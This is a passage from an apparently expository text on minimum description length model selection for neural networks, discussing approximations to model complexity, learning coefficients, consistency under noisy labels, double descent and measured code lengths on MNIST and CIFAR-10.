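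Navarro traces the error to an assumption that the well-fitting parameter values lie well inside the model. The third parameter adds so little variety that the region of good fit extends beyond the model on either side, like a marble embedded in a sheet of paper. Normalised maximum likelihood itself doesn't have this problem at any sample size.

Heck, Moshagen and Erdfelder (2014), in *Model selection by minimum description length*, worked out the sample size below which this reversal occurs. For a smaller model with integral V₁ and a larger one with integral V₂, it is

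2π · (V₁/V₂)^(2/(k₂ − k₁)).

Navarro's integrals give a minimum of about 2,095 observations. For two models of how people remember where they learned something, the minimum was 292 at best and 1,393 when only 5% of the test items were new. An existing clinical data set had only 240 observations per group, so the approximation would have selected the larger model whatever the answers were. For a pair of models from social psychology, the minimum was at least 2,568, but three published experiments had only 1,920 observations each. Above the minimum, the approximation ranks the models' complexities in the right order, but Heck and colleagues warn that the complexity values may still be far off.

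Roos and Zou tested the formulas on Markov models, which predict the next letter of a sequence from the few letters before it. Each extra letter of context multiplies the number of parameters by the size of the alphabet. The table gives complexities in bits for 10,000 letters from a four-letter alphabet. The half-log column follows from the parameter counts, and the other two come from Roos and Zou's simulations.

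| Letters of context | Parameters | Half-log formula | With the constant added | Normalised maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 192 | 1,276 | 640 | 656 |
| 4 | 768 | 5,102 | 1,765 | 1,888 |
| 5 | 3,072 | 20,410 | 3,917 | 4,870 |
| 6 | 12,288 | 81,640 | 3,299 | 10,370 |
| 7 | 49,152 | 326,559 | −35,500 | 16,100 |

Writing out the 10,000 letters takes 20,000 bits, and the complexity under normalised maximum likelihood can never exceed that. The approximation that includes the constant falls when the context grows from five letters to six and is negative at seven, so it selects the largest available model whatever the data. *On Model Selection, Bayesian Networks, and the Fisher Information Integral* reports that the constant also dominates in Bayesian networks unless the examples outnumber the parameters. The plain half-log formula ranks the models correctly by complexity, but its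 values are much too high. At five letters of context it already exceeds 20,000 bits, while the exact complexity is less than a quarter of that. In Roos and Zou's simulations, BIC did much better than the approximation with the constant, but it tended to choose too little context.

The half-log formula can also penalize parameters too little. At n = 10 the penalty is 1.15 nats per parameter, barely more than AIC's 1 nat. Wallace, in *On the Selection of the Order of a Polynomial Model*, generated 1,000 sets of ten noisy points from a wavy curve and used several methods to choose the degree of a polynomial fit. Schwarz's criterion, which uses the half-log formula, chose degree five or higher in 911 of the sets, and its average squared error was 16.4. Wallace's own method, which calculates the precision of each coefficient and makes explicit assumptions about the coefficients' likely size,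 had an average error of 0.19. A few very bad fits account for most of this gap, but the median errors also differed widely, at 0.86 and 0.12. With 100 points and moderate noise, the medians were nearly equal, at 0.011 and 0.009.

### When many weight settings give the same function

Neural networks violate a more basic assumption of the half-log formula, that changing any parameter changes the predictions. If a hidden node's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights don't affect the output, so no number of examples justifies stating them precisely. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that for reasons like this, neither AIC nor BIC applies directly to neural networks.

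Sumio Watanabe developed a replacement, singular learning theory. It measures the share of the weight space taken up by settings whose expected code length per example is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks, this share shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. An outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so specifying this region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. *Patterning* (2026) explains λ as the number of extra bits needed each time ε is halved. In an ordinary model with k parameters, λ is k/2, which gives back the half-log formula, but in a network it can be much smaller.

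The number of bits needed to specify two weights depends on how the network combines them. Suppose that weights a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and that the correct output is always zero. If the weights act separately, so that the excess loss is a² + b², the settings with an excess loss of at most 1/10,000 form a quarter of a disc with radius 0.01. This region covers 0.008% of the square of possible settings, and locating it takes 13.6 bits. If the network multiplies the weights, the excess loss is (ab)², and either weight can be large as long as the other is tiny. The acceptable settings then cover 5.6% of the square, and locating them takes 4.2 bits. With a tolerance of one in a million, the separate weights take 20.3 bits and the multiplied ones take 7.0.

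*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this to MDL by proving that there is a two-part code whose total length exceeds the shortest possible average length by about λ log n. The code's tolerance ε is proportional to 1/n, because n examples aren't enough to distinguish between settings closer than that. The code gives shorter descriptions to functions that many weight settings produce than to functions that need finely tuned weights. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true process exactly, which is unlikely for real networks and data.

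Unlike k/2, the learning coefficient λ depends on what the network has to learn. Kurumadani gives a formula for it. Take a network with one input, one output, no biases and S-shaped (tanh) hidden nodes, and suppose that the true function is zero, so no hidden node is needed. Then 2λ is the number of terms in the sum 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + ... that add up to the number of hidden nodes. For four hidden nodes the sum is 1 + 3, which has two terms, so λ is 1. The ordinary value would be 4, half the network's eight weights. For a hundred hidden nodes the sum has ten terms, so λ is 5 instead of 100. With 10,000 examples, the 200 weights of this network take about 66 bits, compared with 1,329 under the half-log formula. In general Kurumadani's formula gives only an upper bound, but for networks with one input it agrees with the known exact values.

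A true function that is zero everywhere is an extreme case, and at other settings the reduction can be modest. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks whose nodes compute polynomials. Where the weight settings are well behaved in a technical sense, λ is half the number of parameters left after subtracting the architecture's symmetries, which are the continuous changes to the weights that never change the function.

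The sample size also affects how many weights matter. In *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020) counted how many distinguishable settings a model has when the grid spacing is of order 1/√n. Each independent direction in weight space adds about ½ log₂(1 + n·s/2π) bits, where s is the Fisher information along it. A direction with s = 1 adds 2.0 bits at n = 100 and 5.3 bits at n = 10,000. One with s = 0.001 adds 0.01 bits at n = 100, 0.7 at 10,000 and 3.7 at a million. Small networks have many directions with little Fisher information. In simulations with 55 parameters, the effective number of parameters approached 55 only at very large sample sizes.

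Urdshals and colleagues also tested the learning coefficient λ on large networks, using Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. They rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until its average loss rose by 0.5, then compared the number of values needed at that point with an estimate of λ. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98), in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. This is good evidence that λ tracks how much precision the weights need, although some stages of training fell outside the fitted range. The estimates of λ also depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

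With the learning coefficient λ in place of the parameter count, the crossover formula also applies to two solutions within one network. Suppose one setting of the weights has a λ of 10, and another has a λ of 50 but saves 0.01 bits per example. Their total description lengths are equal when 40 log₂ n = 0.01n, at about 64,000 examples. The half-log formula gives both solutions the same model description length because they have the same number of weights, so the better-fitting one would have the shorter total at every sample size.

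## Whether the chosen network size settles as data grow

Gao and colleagues expected the smallest network with low training error to stop changing as the training set grew. Whether it does depends on the process that produces the examples and on the networks available. If one of the networks matches that process exactly, the chosen size settles. If none does, but larger networks keep getting closer, the chosen size keeps growing with the data. If the labels are noisy in a way that does not fit the code, MDL can keep choosing a poor model no matter how many examples there are. The chosen size is the size of the smallest model containing the network with the shortest total description, which is the model a two-part code selects under Grünwald's definition.

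### When one of the candidates matches the source

A selection rule is consistent if the probability that it picks the best available model approaches 1 as the sample grows. MDL is consistent in ordinary cases because a model too small to match the source uses a fixed average number of extra bits per example. Its total excess therefore grows in proportion to n, while the bits saved by its shorter description grow only in proportion to log n. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the fair-coin model uses about 0.007 extra bits per toss, and the model with an adjustable bias needs ½ log₂ n bits for its extra parameter. On average, the fair-coin model gives the shorter total up to about 650 tosses, and the adjustable model does after that.

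A model with spare parameters cannot predict new examples better than the model that matches the source, but it fits the training examples slightly better because it can also fit their chance patterns. In an ordinary model this gain averages half a nat (0.72 bits) per spare parameter, whether there are a hundred examples or a million. The penalty per spare parameter is half the log of the number of examples, so it keeps rising and in a large enough sample almost always exceeds the gain.

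The gain in fit from adding a spare parameter varies from sample to sample. Twice this gain, in nats, roughly follows the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. This distribution determines the chance that a selection rule accepts the parameter.

| Examples (n) | Chance that BIC accepts the parameter | Chance that AIC accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2% | 15.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.24% | 15.7% |
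| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 15.7% |

BIC uses the half-log penalty and is therefore consistent. AIC is not, because its penalty stays at one nat, so selecting by AIC includes the useless parameter in about one dataset in six, however many examples each dataset contains.

Hidden nodes complicate this argument, because many weight settings can give the same function. A network with two hidden nodes matches a source that has one if the spare node's outgoing weight is zero, or if both nodes have the same incoming weights and share the outgoing weight in any proportion. The usual theory assumes a single best setting, so it doesn't limit how much the spare node can improve the fit by matching chance patterns in the data. Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, cites a 2003 result of Fukumizu's that this gain can grow at least as fast as log n if the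 weights can be arbitrarily large. BIC's penalty also grows as log n, so it may never outgrow the gain.

Rynkiewicz proved that the problem disappears if the weights stay within fixed limits, as they do in any computer. The gain from spare nodes then stays bounded, and a penalised rule finds the true number of hidden nodes with probability approaching 1, provided the penalty for an extra node grows without limit but more slowly than n. BIC's penalty meets both conditions, but the robot-arm code uses a fixed 80 bits per node, so its penalty does not grow. The proof also assumes bell-curve noise, no nodes whose incoming weights are all close to zero, and an upper limit on the number of nodes, which can be as high as a million. *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (2010) repeats the theorem and adds that once the number of nodes is known, classical statistical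 methods can easily prune the useless weights.

These results describe the limit and don't show how much data is needed before the right size is chosen. *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* (2022) used simulations to compare BIC with the common practice of choosing a network by its performance on held-out data. BIC was more likely to recover the true network, and the small networks it chose still predicted new data well.

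### Networks for short programs and simple grammars

Noiseless data allow a more direct argument. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, consider examples generated by a short program in a small language with loops, comparisons and basic arithmetic. One such program tests whether a number is prime by multiplying pairs of smaller numbers and checking whether any product equals it. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that every program in the language has an equivalent network. The network's description is short because its weights repeat, and the encoding states a repeated block once with the number of repetitions. If the program has L statements and V variables, and no value exceeds B while it runs, the description length is at most a constant times L³V² ln B.

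The chosen network is the shortest one that gets all n training examples right. If the program's own network takes s bits, the chosen one takes at most s. The number of networks that short is at most exponential in s. A network that errs on a fraction ε of inputs gets n random examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Once εn is well above s, probably no network that short with error ε gets every example right, so the chosen network's error is at most of order s/n. Its length also has to settle as n grows. New examples can only rule networks out, so the length never falls, and it can't exceed s.

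For prime numbers up to N, the error is of order (ln N)/n. About one in ln N of these numbers is prime, so a network that always answered "not prime" would have an error rate of only about 1/ln N. The result is therefore informative only when n is much larger than (ln N)². For numbers up to a billion, (ln N)² is about 430, and for numbers up to a billion billion it is only four times as large. The theorem omits constants that could greatly increase the required sample. It also gives no method for finding the shortest network, because the proof only counts networks.

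The formal language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's, so a network has to count to predict when a string ends. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a small network by hand that does this and compared it with the best network trained in the usual way. They used 950 training strings with at most 21 a's and 50 validation strings with at most 71. The trained network first failed at 73 a's, while the hand-built one was right on every string up to 1,500. The hand-built network was not an optimum of the standard training loss, with or without the usual penalties on weights, but it was an optimum of the MDL total.

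*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six languages. They encoded each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes few bits and the smaller number 1,117/50,000 takes many. For each language, they started with a network that solves the task perfectly and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates networks and keeps those with the best scores. The table compares MDL with the squared-weight penalty. The last two columns show how much longer the code for the test strings was than the theoretical optimum.

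| Language | Starting network | Chosen by MDL | Chosen with squared-weight penalty | Test excess, MDL | Test excess, squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 bits | 139 | 600 | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 bits | 241 | 602 | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 113 bits | 113 | 1,140 | 0.1% | 10.7% |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 579 bits | 327 | 2,248 | 2.0% | 21.3% |
| Nested addition formulas | 967 bits | 431 | 1,200 | −0.4% | 1.4% |
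| Fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 | 1,330 | 2.0% | 21.0% |

The training samples were small, at about 500 strings each for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and the English fragment. I estimated these counts by dividing the total bits in each sample by the average bits per string, which for aⁿbⁿ are 1,532 and 2.94.

With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the aⁿbⁿ network grew from 139 to 460 bits. It encoded the training strings in only 31 fewer bits than the network MDL chose, so its total description length under MDL was 290 bits longer. It also gave probability zero to some symbols that occurred in the test strings.

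On strings of two kinds of brackets, an MDL search replaced a perfect network with a shorter, slightly imperfect one. The shorter network saved 252 bits of description but needed about 0.05 more bits per test string, so the perfect network would have the shorter total only from roughly 5,000 strings on, unless a shorter perfect network exists. As data grow, the chosen network can therefore stay too small for some time before its size settles. Abudy and colleagues did not test this by varying the sample size. Their searches also started from correct networks, so the results show which networks score better under MDL, not whether a search from scratch would find them.

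### When larger networks always come closer

Like the robot arm, most sources probably match no finite network exactly. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, found a bound that covers such cases. It appears in its right form in *Correction to “Minimum Complexity Density Estimation”*, which they published the same year:

min over q of [ L(q)/n + D(p‖q) ].

Here p is the true distribution, q is a candidate, L(q) is the number of bits needed to describe the candidate, and D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits per example needed when coding with q instead of p. The expression is the total description length K + n·r divided by n, minus the bits per example that even the true distribution would need. Barron and Cover call it the index of resolvability and prove that it bounds how quickly the chosen distribution approaches the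 true one.

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the minimum moves to longer candidates that are closer to p. If D(p‖q) is zero for some candidate, a longer one cannot improve on it, and the chosen size stops growing. If D(p‖q) is never zero but can be made as small as desired, a longer candidate eventually replaces each one chosen, so the size never settles, although the error still goes to zero.

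Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, worked out a rate for networks with one hidden layer. With k hidden nodes, the squared error of the best possible network is at most of order C²/k, where C measures how rapidly the target function varies. Estimating the weights from n examples adds an error of order (kd/n) log n, where d is the number of inputs. More nodes reduce the approximation error and increase the estimation error. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, at

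k ≈ C √(n / (d log n)),

which gives a squared error of order C √((d log n)/n). With C = 1, two inputs and the unknown constants left out, the formula gives 3 hidden nodes for 100 examples, 23 for 10,000 and 190 for a million. Ten thousand times as many examples support about 58 times as many nodes, so the number of weights per example falls even as the network grows.

A researcher usually doesn't know C, but Barron showed that an MDL-type rule, which chooses k from the data, satisfies a similar bound without needing to know it. The rate also worsens little as inputs are added. Approximating these functions with k curves fixed in advance, such as polynomials, gives a worst-case squared error of at least order (1/k)^(2/d), apart from a factor that depends on C and d. With ten inputs, halving that error takes 32 times as many curves, whereas a network needs only twice as many nodes. However,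 C can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

This suggests that the best network size for the robot arm would keep growing slowly instead of stabilising. The growth might well be slower than the formula indicates, because the bound also covers functions much less smooth than sines and cosines.

Barron's theorem requires a heavier penalty than plain MDL uses. For squared error and outputs in a range of width b, the weight on the model cost must exceed 5b²/3. With a Gaussian code, plain MDL's weight is 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance. Because the outputs are confined to that range, σ² is at most b²/4, so plain MDL's weight is at most b²/2, less than a third of what the theorem needs. Barron left open whether the lighter weight would be enough. *From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy* (Zhang, 2006) later improved some of the classical convergence results for MDL.

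### Why the switch can come late

Even when MDL eventually chooses the right size, it can keep choosing a smaller model after a larger one has begun to predict better. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) illustrates this with the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. It compares a Markov model that predicts each character from the previous one with another that uses the previous two. The one-character model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits. After that the two-character model predicted better, but its total description became shorter only at about 310,000 characters. Over the 210,000 characters in between, a rule that compares totals uses the worse predictor and spends about 0.19 extra bits per character.

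Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. The larger model predicts badly while it is still learning its parameters, and those early losses stay in its total loss long after its predictions improve.

In an ordinary model, estimating k parameters from n examples adds about k/(2n) nats to the average loss on a new example. For the invented networks with 20 and 100 parameters, the 80 extra parameters add about 58/n bits, which drops below the larger network's saving of 0.20 bits per example at about 290 examples. The larger network predicts better from then on, but under the half-log formula its total description length becomes shorter only at about 2,200 examples. This delay is a factor of about ln n, so it lengthens as the networks grow.

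AIC switches at about 290 examples on average. Its penalty is one nat per parameter. Half of that cancels the gain from fitting chance patterns in the training set, and the other half accounts for the loss that imprecise parameters cause on n new examples. AIC is therefore a rule for prediction. When no candidate model matches the source, it often predicts as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, while MDL and BIC can do worse by a factor that grows with log n. But when a candidate does match the source, AIC keeps accepting unnecessary parameters no matter how many examples there are.

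Histograms are a simple example of this conflict. For n observations from a smooth distribution, using about n^(1/3) equal-width bars is the best policy in the worst case, which gives 5 bars for 100 observations and 100 for a million. If the distribution is flat, one bar is right, but a researcher following this policy keeps adding useless ones as the data grow. Bayesian model selection would find the single bar but seems to predict less well on smooth distributions. Van Erven and colleagues cite a theorem that suggests an extra factor of (log n)^(2/3) in the accumulated loss of Bayesian averaging. Their simulations agreed, but they had no formal proof.

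Van Erven and colleagues proposed a code that avoids much of the delay. It gives prior probability to sequences of models, such as the one-character model up to some point in the novel and the two-character model afterwards. On Wilde's text, this code followed the better predictor almost at once. They proved that selection based on it is consistent under broad conditions and reaches the best rate for histograms. Yang had shown in 2005 that in some regression problems no method can achieve both consistency and the best rate. Van Erven and colleagues suspect that the results are compatible because their analysis adds up the loss over all sample sizes for one fixed source, while Yang lets the worst source change with the sample size. They have not proved this explanation.

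Some Bayesians blamed the models. If either Markov model were a realistic account of the novel, they argued, the chance of beating the Bayesian mixture by 40,000 bits would be at most 2^(−40,000), so the sensible response is to find better models. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models help, but say that people have to work with wrong ones all the time.

### Noisy labels that do not fit the code

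With two classes, a common two-part code first encodes a classification rule and then identifies the training examples that the rule gets wrong. If the rule is wrong on a share e of n examples, the second part takes about n·H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The code corresponds to noise that gives every label the same chance of being wrong, whatever the input.

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004), Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem where the noise is different and MDL is inconsistent. An infinite list of rules contains one good rule near the top, with an error rate of, say, 10%. Each of the other rules is always right on easy examples, which make up 60% of the total, and guesses at random on the rest, so it errs 20% of the time.

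With 1,000 examples, about 400 are hard. A given bad rule gets all of them right with probability 2^(−400), so among roughly the first 2^400 bad rules there is probably one that makes no mistakes. Stating its position in the list takes about 400 bits, and there are no errors to describe. The good rule takes only a few bits to state, but describing its roughly 100 errors takes about 469. MDL therefore chooses the bad rule. With 10,000 examples the totals are about 4,000 and 4,690 bits, so MDL again chooses a bad rule. In the earlier examples the model's description length grew like log n, but here it grows in proportion to n, because each larger sample requires a different rule much further down the list.

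A bad rule can win in this way if its error rate is below H(e)/2, where e is the error rate of the good one. With a best rule at 10%, the chosen rule can therefore err up to 23% of the time, however large the sample. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, found the exact worst case. In their construction the bad rules err independently on all examples and not only on hard ones. A rule with error rate L′ gets n examples right with probability (1 − L′)^n, so the first perfect one lies near position (1 − L′)^(−n) and takes about n log₂(1/(1 − L′)) bits to state. For 1,000 examples and a 20% error rate that is only 322 bits, which leaves room for worse rules to win. If the best rule has error rate L\*, the two totals are equal when

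L′ = 1 − 2^(−H(L\*)).

Zhu and Srebro proved that no source and no code for the rules can make the limiting error any higher.

| Error of the best rule | Grünwald and Langford's construction | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 23.4% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 39.4% |
| 40% | 48.5% | 49.0% |

If the best rule is better than chance, the chosen rule is too, in the limit of infinite data. But its error can still be larger than the best rule's, and the proportional increase is greatest when the best rule is nearly perfect. If the best rule has an error of 1%, the chosen rule's error can be more than five times as large, and this ratio has no upper limit as the best rule's error approaches zero.

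The construction needs an infinite list of rules, and Grünwald and Langford note that MDL remains consistent when the set of rules is simple enough, for example when it is finite. If stating the k-th rule takes d log k bits instead of log k, their argument works only for error rates below H(e)/(2d). They also acknowledge that their rules output only a class, while networks usually output probabilities, and whether the result holds for such networks remains open.

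When every label has the same chance of being wrong, MDL eventually reaches the best error on any given problem. But for any sample size n, however large, there are problems on which the chosen rule is still noticeably worse than the best one. Zhu and Srebro bound the error on such problems by 2L\*(1 − L\*), where L\* is the best rule's error. If the best rule errs 10% of the time, the bound is 18%.

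They also studied weighting the model cost by λ in the total. Ordinary MDL has λ = 1. At λ = ½, if the best rule errs more than about 11% of the time, the limiting error can be no better than guessing. Larger weights help, but at any fixed λ the error can stay above the best rule's. The worst-case excess vanishes if λ grows without limit but more slowly than n/log n, where n is the number of examples. At weights above about 10n, the model cost outweighs the evidence in the examples and the error can approach 50%.

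A weight of √n is well within the allowed range. With 1,000 examples it is about 32, so the 322-bit description of the bad rule counts as more than 10,000 bits. The good rule totals fewer than 600 bits, so MDL chooses it. The excess error then shrinks roughly like 1/√n. Grünwald and Langford had already proved consistency for much the same rule, which minimises the training error plus √((ln(1/P) + ln n)/(2n)), where P is the prior probability of the classifier.

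These limits concern the worst possible code, and a particular code can do much better. With λ = 0, the method picks the shortest rule that reproduces every training label, including the noisy ones, and under the worst code its error can approach 100%. Under Chatterjee and Sudijono's network code, if a fraction ρ of the training labels is corrupted, the shortest network that reproduces all of them has an error of order ρ + 1/n on new examples.

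The heavier weight also postpones every crossover. In the invented example, the 1,000-bit network overtook the 200-bit one at 4,000 examples. With a weight of √n, it would do so only at 16 million. Zhu and Srebro's theorem gives a smaller optimal weight, √(n/(K + log n)), where K is the number of bits needed to describe the best rule. With K = 1,000, the crossover comes at about 16,000 examples, where the weight is close to 4. A researcher would have to know K in advance to choose this weight.

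## Large networks that do well on small samples

If each weight takes half of log₂ n bits to encode, the labels of 100 two-class examples can offset about 30 weights. In practice, however, networks with far more weights than examples often predict better than small ones. Defenders of MDL usually reply that the number of weights is a poor guide to the number of bits needed to encode a network. Researchers have tested this by measuring code lengths, and the results depend heavily on the code used.

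### Fifty faces and 18,210 weights

In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) trained networks to recognise ten people from five photographs of each. The networks had 6 to 14 hidden nodes and 7,810 to 18,210 weights. The largest, with 364 weights per training photograph, made the fewest errors on both the training photographs and 50 new ones of the same people. The researchers deliberately left out the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as a penalty on the weights. Training all the networks for twice as long made little difference.

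Each label names one of ten equally common people, which takes 3.3 bits, so listing all 50 labels takes 166 bits. At n = 50, the half-log formula gives 2.8 bits per weight, so a network with more than 58 weights would take more bits than the list. The largest network would take about 51,000 bits, about 300 times as many as the list.

In a second experiment, Lawrence and colleagues generated examples from a random network with 20 inputs and ten hidden nodes, then trained networks with 10 to 50 hidden nodes on them. With 2,000 examples and with 20,000, networks with 40 hidden nodes had the lowest average error on new data, although ten were enough to reproduce the source exactly. With 200 examples, fewer than the 221 weights of the ten-node network, 30 nodes did best, but every size predicted poorly, and networks with five to nine nodes did even worse.

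Their explanation is that extra nodes seem to help training get past flat regions and poor solutions. None of the networks reached the zero error that was possible in principle, and they expected the larger networks' advantage to disappear if training found the best weights for the ten-node network. With 20,000 examples, the advantage did shrink when they compared the best run at each size instead of the average. They also warned against concluding that oversized networks are always preferable. Easier training explains why a large network can fit the 50 photographs better, but it doesn't explain why a network with 18,210 weights also did well on new photographs.

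### Double descent

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, at many widths, from small to very large. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and gave 15% of the photographs random labels. As the network got wider, its error on new photographs fell, rose to a peak and then fell again. The peak came at the width where the network could only just fit all the training labels. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had named this pattern double descent the year before.

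Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. They conjecture that test error peaks where this number is about equal to n. The number depends on how long training lasts as well as on the weights, and a large network can go through both descents in a single training run. Wrong labels made the peak much stronger. With clean labels, test error on CIFAR-10 only leveled off, but it still peaked on a similar data set with 100 classes.

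Adding examples moves the peak towards larger networks, so a network well past the peak with a small sample can be at the peak with a larger one. In German-to-English translation, some networks had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 examples than after training on 4,000. On CIFAR-10, four times as many examples brought no improvement for a range of network sizes.

These networks had sizes fixed in advance, not chosen by description length, and each was trained until it fitted its examples as well as it could. The results therefore don't show that choosing a size by MDL gives a bad one. They do contradict the simpler idea that more weights always mean more overfitting.

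An invented example shows how a peak in error can arise. Suppose the true output is always 0, but noise has changed it to 0.1 at x = 1 and to −0.1 at x = 1.1. A model with two weights, a + bx, fits both points only with a = 2.1 and b = −2, so it predicts −1.9 at x = 2. Now add a third weight for another input, z, which is 1 for the first example and −1 for the second. Infinitely many settings fit both points, including one with a = 0, b = 0 and a weight of 0.1 on z. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches almost exactly that setting if all the weights start at zero, because for linear models it then finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If z is 1 or −1 at x = 2, the prediction there is off by only about 0.1.

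The table gives the description lengths, leaving out a constant that is the same for all three models. The calculations use weights on a grid with spacing 0.1, a Gaussian code with standard deviation 1 for the weights, and noise with standard deviation 0.1.

| Weights | Error at x = 2 | Bits for the weights | Extra bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a constant) | 0 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
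| 2 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 13.9 | 0 | 13.9 |

The description length also peaks at the two-weight model, because its large, finely balanced weights take more bits to encode than three small ones. MDL would still choose the constant, which has the shortest total and predicts best.

### What later work made of the peak

Several researchers have since argued that double descent looks strange mainly because the horizontal axis counts weights. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) measured effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. This number was computed from the training data alone, but it closely tracked test performance among networks with almost no training loss, and it fell as networks grew past the peak in test error. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated how many parameters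 a network effectively uses when it predicts new examples, and found that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that double descent also occurs in linear models, that physicists had described it three decades before Belkin, and that larger networks in the second descent can be more compressible.

The peak also seems to matter less in practice than the first experiments suggested. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 work, says the peak appears when training is done without early stopping or regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this is one reason studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find a peak.

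Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, traced much of the double descent peak in test loss to predicting with a single trained network. They compared ordinary training with approximate Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of many weight settings in proportion to each setting's probability given the data. To approximate this average, they added random noise at each training step, which kept the weights moving among plausible settings, and combined the predictions from eight such runs. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, ordinary training produced the usual peak, while the averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak.

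Cheng and Spiegel then made all the labels random, so the best possible prediction gave each class a probability of one tenth, for a loss of 2.303 nats. Near the peak, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 nats because they made confident predictions about unpredictable labels. The averaged prediction had a loss of 2.303 nats. This fits the statistician Radford Neal's argument that Bayesian averaging removes the need to limit a network's size when data are few. Cheng and Spiegel could not show that their runs had sampled the weights properly, but doubling the length of the runs changed the loss by at most 0.019 nats. Their theory gives only an upper bound on the test loss, so it doesn't prove that using a single network explains the peak in general.

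### Measuring the bits

Even if the number of weights is not the description length, it takes evidence to show that large networks have short descriptions. Blier and Ollivier measured description lengths in 2018 on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The table gives the number of bits, in thousands, that Alice needs to send all the training labels.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
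|---|---|---|
| Labels without a network | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after specialised compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22 to 24 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Prequential code, switching between networks | 4.05 | 34.6 |

The figures for the two codes that send the weights directly don't include the bits needed to send the labels, so the true totals are larger. Even after specialised compression, the CIFAR-10 network takes more than 80 times as many bits as the labels, so these codes are useless here. If they were the only way to describe a network, MDL would reject good image classifiers.

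The variational code, which counts only the precision that the weights need, saves bits. But it was shortest for small networks, and the network with the shortest code on CIFAR-10 classified only 62% of new photographs correctly. The prequential code, which sends each block of labels using a network trained on the earlier blocks, took about half as many bits, and its network classified 93% correctly. On MNIST, the prequential code took 0.07 bits per digit, compared with 3.32 for sending the labels alone. Blier and Ollivier concluded that having many parameters does not prevent compression.

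They could not say why the variational code did so badly. Training may not have found the best distribution over the weights, or independent Gaussians may be a poor match for the true posterior. The exact Bayesian code might also be longer than the prequential one. Cheng and Spiegel's results make the Gaussians a more likely cause than averaging itself, although they didn't measure code lengths for whole data sets.

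A large network can have a short description if it is trained along only a small number of random directions in weight space. Alice and Bob generate the starting weights and the directions from a shared random seed. Alice trains only the distances to move along those directions, so those distances are all she has to send Bob. For a standard small network on MNIST, 290 distances were enough for 90% accuracy, or 9,280 bits at 32 bits each. CIFAR-10 needed 2,900 distances for 70% accuracy.

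Large networks still predicted poorly after only a few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than guessing after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length fell below that of an uncompressed list of the labels only after about 5,000. This is the catch-up phenomenon that van Erven and colleagues described. Switching between networks of different sizes saved about 11,000 bits. Switching between copies of one large network trained for different lengths of time saved nearly as much, bringing the total code length to 34,900 bits. A small network was therefore hardly necessary for the early examples, as long as the large one could stop training early.

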